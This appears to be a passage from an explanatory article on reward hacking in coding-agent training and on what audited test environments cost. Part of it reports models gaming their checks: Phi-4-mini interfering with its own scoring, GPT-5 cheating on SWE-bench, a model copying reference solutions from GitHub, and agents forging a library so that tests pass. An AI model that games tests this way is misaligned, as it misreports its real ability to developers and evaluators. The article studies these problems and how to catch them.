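| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to review and approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

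An evaluator can look at what the model did before choosing among the three rows. A developer who trains on unmonitored test results has in effect already chosen the last row, because every pass earns the reward.

### Why small models don't settle the question

Zhang found no sign of deliberate gaming in the leaky-suite runs, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters may have been too small to find a trick that earned reward. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows. If a trick appears on average once in 10,000 attempts, a run of 6,400 attempts will more likely than not miss it. A run of a million attempts would include it about a hundred times, and each time training could make it more common.

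Small models can learn to cheat when the opportunity is obvious. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, could interfere with its own scoring. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the tasks. Cheating depends on whether the model can find a trick, and stronger models can probably find more of them, as the newer attacking model did in Rajan's audit.

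MBPP tasks are also very short. A large project has more for the tests to miss and more for a model to exploit, which may be why GPT-5 cheated so much more on SWE-bench than on LiveCodeBench. Checking can also get harder as models improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, working without a reference solution, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

Stronger models don't necessarily behave worse. They can solve more tasks without cheating, which leaves fewer tasks where cheating is the only way to earn a reward, and some newer models cheated less than their predecessors. ImpossibleBench and METR tested finished models, so their results can't show how much of the cheating came from faulty rewards in training.

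Answering that would require an experiment like Zhang's with a stronger model, longer tasks and many more attempts. Zhang names two warning signs for such a run: a growing number of rewarded false positives, and a growing share of groups in which the only programs that pass are wrong.

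## What a reliable check costs

Better tests would prevent many of these errors, but somebody has to pay for them. Suppose a developer spends *F* on building and auditing an environment, uses it to score *N* attempts, and pays *m* each time the tests run. The average cost of a check is then

*F*/*N* + *m*

This is the earlier cost of judging *N* attempts with tests, *C* + *Nr*, divided by *N*. But besides writing the tests, *F* includes getting the project to run, trying tasks that turn out not to work, and checking the remaining tasks for errors.

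People who call code cheap to check usually mean that *m*, the marginal cost of each check, is low. They can often ignore *F*, the fixed cost, because it is divided across many checks. A $500 environment adds $500 to the cost of a check if the developer uses it once, but only 50 cents per check if the developer uses it 1,000 times.

*N* varies a lot. In each of their training runs on SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues made 10,240 attempts at 512 tasks, or 20 per task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume 64 attempts per task in a run and five uses of each task, or 320 attempts per task in total. They work at Mechanize, a company that builds environments.

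### How long an environment stays useful

A developer can't raise *N* forever, because a model learns nothing under GRPO from a task it always solves. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment companies for Epoch AI's newsletter, and one interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Of the 1,087 tasks left after the SWE-Gym audit, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 379 in all eight attempts before any training. More of the tasks would be too easy for a stronger model, though it might start to learn from some of the 138 that the small model never solved.

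Stronger models also expose flaws that weaker ones never reached. While repairing SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of them. If a flaw like this makes a $500 environment unusable after 50 attempts instead of 1,000, each check costs $10 instead of 50 cents. Fixing the flaw adds to *F*, and the developer may have to throw away what the model learned from exploiting it.

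### What one run costs

A single run is cheap even for a fairly large project. SWE-smith stopped any test run that took longer than two minutes, and a more recent project gave each container four processor cores. Assuming a core costs 5 cents an hour, two minutes on four cores would cost about two thirds of a cent. At that rate, scoring all 10,240 attempts in one of Zhang and colleagues' runs would cost about $68.

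Waiting for tests can cost more than the processors that run them. Coding agents also run tests while they work, and the expensive chips that run the model may sit idle during the tests unless the developer gives them other attempts to work on. Dan and colleagues found that the model GLM-5.3 spent 30% to 58% of its working time testing, building and checking code, depending on the software around it. Those shares include the time the model took to write each command, so the waiting itself was shorter.

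Making a run more reliable usually makes it slower. Dan and colleagues score each patch in a fresh container, because some agents had passed the tests by forging a missing library outside their patch. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) runs a project's full test suite to catch side effects, and runs each candidate task three times to find tests with unstable results. But full test suites can also fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. Dan and colleagues had to limit the tests on 253 tasks to the relevant parts of the project to keep runs from exceeding their time limit or running out of memory.

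Even an hour on four cores would cost only 20 cents at the assumed price, so *m* usually stays small and *F* makes up most of the cost of a reliable check.

### Building environments automatically

A developer who wants tasks from real projects first has to get those projects running, and this often fails. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) started with about 153,400 candidate tasks in Python. A model wrote installation instructions, which worked for at least one task in only 31% of the projects, and 21,336 tasks remained. The second version covers 20 languages and kept 32,079 of about 580,000 candidates.

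Failed builds can take much longer than successful ones. *CXXCrafter* (2025) describes an agent that built 75 of 100 C and C++ projects. Successful builds took about 15 minutes on average and failed ones took 2.67 hours, so the 25 failures used almost four fifths of the total time. Model fees, including those for failures, were only 41 cents per successful build, but the experiment left more than 50 terabytes of container data. In the tests described in *MEnvAgent* (2026), one older automatic builder took between 41 minutes and 2.2 hours per task and produced a usable build at most 21% of the time.

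*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this work by building one environment per project and inserting many bugs into it. The team made 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. That is less than 3 cents per task, or about 4 cents if the researcher's time is worth $25 an hour. The $1,360 paid for written descriptions of only about 10,000 tasks, and describing the rest would have cost roughly another $1,000. The environments take up 295 gigabytes, while the team estimates that a separate one for every task would need 50 to 150 terabytes.

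The price of a SWE-smith task is a poor guide to its value for training. In one comparison, the team trained a small model on solutions to four kinds of inserted bug and measured how many SWE-bench Verified tasks it then solved. The model solved the most tasks, 9.2%, after training on bugs made by undoing real pull requests, which cost 5.53 cents per candidate. Bugs made by a simple program, which cost nothing in model fees, gave 8.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. Bugs that a model added on request cost 0.38 cents per candidate and gave 5.7%.

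Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, took the more expensive approach of building an environment for each real pull request. Their agents wrote the installation files and test scripts on 64 machines over about two weeks. The team spent $891,000 on 45,320 environments, or $19.66 each. They started with 572,114 pull requests and spent an average of about $1.56 on each, so much of the cost of a working environment may come from failed attempts.

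The team then spent another $576,000 to have a model attempt each task four times and to select tasks of suitable difficulty. They trained only on solutions to tasks that the model had solved once or twice. About 9,000 environments remained, at a total cost of $163 each. This overstates the cost of checking, because part of the money paid for the 13,000 solutions that the team used as training data. As with SWE-Gym, selecting tasks by how often a model solved them did little to show whether the tests were right.

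### Buying tasks

Labs also pay other companies to make tasks. Most of the prices that Barber and Denain heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task, though especially complex software tasks rarely cost as much as $20,000. Exclusive rights to a task or environment cost four to five times as much as shared ones. These figures are rough because they come from unnamed people, some of whom sell environments.

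A price of $200 to $2,000 adds $0.63 to $6.25 to each check when spread over 320 attempts, and $10 to $100 when spread over 20.

A buyer can also spread the cost over several tasks. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the AI industry, describes a simulated website as a one-time purchase of about $20,000. If such a site supports 200 tasks, it costs $100 per task. Barber and Denain report that coding environments more often contain a single task, partly because preparing a project for a task is relatively cheap.

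Erdil and colleagues argue that labs should spend more on each task because training on it costs so much. They estimate that an attempt will soon use about 500,000 tokens, which would cost $7.50 at the price customers then paid for Grok 4. At that rate, 320 attempts at a task would cost $2,400, so a lab that saves a few hundred dollars on a bad task may waste far more on computing power. Mechanize profits if labs accept this argument. A lab's own computing costs may also be well below what it charges customers, but the reasoning still seems sound if they are several times lower.

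### Finding and fixing errors

Models can find errors in tests for very little money, as Rajan's audits show. The execution checks on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks cost $14.36 in model fees, or about 29 cents per task. Of this, $10.18 paid for three rounds of attacks on the tests and $4.18 for comparing the patches that passed with the reference solutions. Other audits compared patches that had already passed:

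| Training data | Patches compared | Model fees | Fee per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | $45.88 | 5.3 cents |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | $26.75 | 5.5 cents |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | $2.51 | 0.7 cents |

These amounts leave out Rajan's own time and the cost of running the containers. They are also low because other people had already built the environments and written the reference solutions. Repairing tests cost no more, but it worked less well. Four versions of an automatic repair process cost $2.13 to $5.57 each, and none fixed more than two of the eight tasks that needed repair.

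Human review costs far more. For SWE-bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues first had models look for problems in the tasks. One model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution. The team also ran four combinations of model and agent software on every task, and another model judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure. These two audits flagged 200 of the 731 tasks.

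Twenty-three contracted engineers then spent 404 hours deciding which flags were right, or about two hours per flagged task. They had to cite the lines that supported each decision, and the most serious flags got a second independent review. The flag was wrong on 45 tasks. When the engineers changed a task's instructions, another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve it from the new text. The team kept the change only if that solution passed the tests.

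In total, the team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and retired 89. Dividing 404 hours by these 480 tasks wouldn't give the time per repair, because Dan and colleagues attribute the hours to the flagged tasks, and many repairs came from other rounds of work. More than half of the repairs, 228, dealt with the grading software or the container. Some of these were simple, such as setting the software to run fewer tests.

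The engineers also didn't write new tests. When the existing ones were too weak, the team almost always retired the task. This may help explain why Rajan could still find wrong patches that passed the repaired benchmark's tests. Most of the 404 hours went to finding tasks that were unfair or unclear, and a similar effort to strengthen the tests would take additional time.

### A worked example

These figures give a rough estimate of what a reliable check costs. Suppose a developer builds environments at Fu and colleagues' price of $163 each, and engineers review them at the SWE-bench Pro V2 project's rate of 33 minutes per task (404 hours for 731 tasks). At an assumed $100 an hour, the review adds $55. Rajan's model checks would add only another 29 cents.

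The review will also reject some tasks, and the remaining ones have to cover their cost. Dan and colleagues retired 12% of theirs. If the developer loses the same share, each surviving task costs $218 / 0.88, or about $250. With 320 attempts and two thirds of a cent per run, the average cost of a check is

$250/320 + $0.007 ≈ $0.79

More than 99% of this is *F*/*N*. A single SWE-Gym training run makes 20 attempts per task, and at that number a check costs $12.51. A developer who only filters a dataset may make fewer attempts. With four per task, as in Fu and colleagues' project, a check costs over $62.

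Now suppose an engineer grades each attempt instead, which takes 15 minutes and costs $25. A model could also grade it against a rubric, a written list of what a good solution must do. Erdil and colleagues put the average record of an attempt at a demanding task at about 100,000 tokens. Reading that much costs 20 cents at $2 per million tokens, the price of GPT-4.1 given in *AgentSynth* (2025), a paper on generating computer tasks automatically. Writing the rubric might take an engineer an hour.

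Both alternatives still need the $163 environment, because the agent has to run the project while it works:

| Who checks | One-time cost | Cost per attempt | Total for 20 attempts | Total for 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited tests | $250 | $0.007 | $250 | $252 |
| Model with a rubric | $263 | $0.20 | $267 | $327 |
| Engineer | $163 | $25 | $663 | $8,163 |

Tests become cheaper than the engineer after four attempts, and after 320 they cost about 3% as much. Cheaper labour makes little difference. At the $25 an hour that *AgentSynth* uses for graduate students, the human grading would still cost about $2,160.

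The cost gap between tests and a model judge is much smaller, and a cheaper model or a shorter rubric could easily make the judge cheaper than the tests. A judge might well be the cheapest option for a task that doesn't need an environment, such as a short function. The choice between the two therefore depends less on price than on which makes fewer mistakes and which is harder for a model in training to exploit.

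The estimate for tests may be too low for raw data. People had already screened the SWE-bench Pro tasks and written requirements for them, while Fu and colleagues' tasks came from an automatic process. Zhang and colleagues kept only 48% of the SWE-Gym tasks they audited. If our developer kept the same share, *F* would rise to about $454 and a check would cost $1.43 with 320 attempts.

An audit can pay for itself even at these prices. If 12% of the tasks are too faulty to use and training on each costs $2,400, as Erdil and colleagues estimate, finding them before training saves an average of $292 in computing power per task audited. The engineers' review costs $55 per task, so it would break even if training cost about $450 per task, without counting any harm the faulty tasks might do to the model.

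### Unpublished costs

The biggest gap is in what AI labs themselves spend. Barber and Denain cite a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. But converting such a total into a cost per check requires knowing how many tasks it buys and how many attempts the lab makes at each.

The prices of commissioned tasks also don't show what share pays for auditing, or how many tasks the buyer later rejects. Dan and colleagues report the engineers' hours but not their pay or the cost of the models used in the audit. Each run may also cost labs much more than two thirds of a cent once the cost of idle chips is included.

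The most important missing number is probably *N*. Erdil and colleagues assume five uses per task rather than measuring it. In the worked example, reducing the number of attempts from 320 to 20 makes each check about 16 times as expensive.
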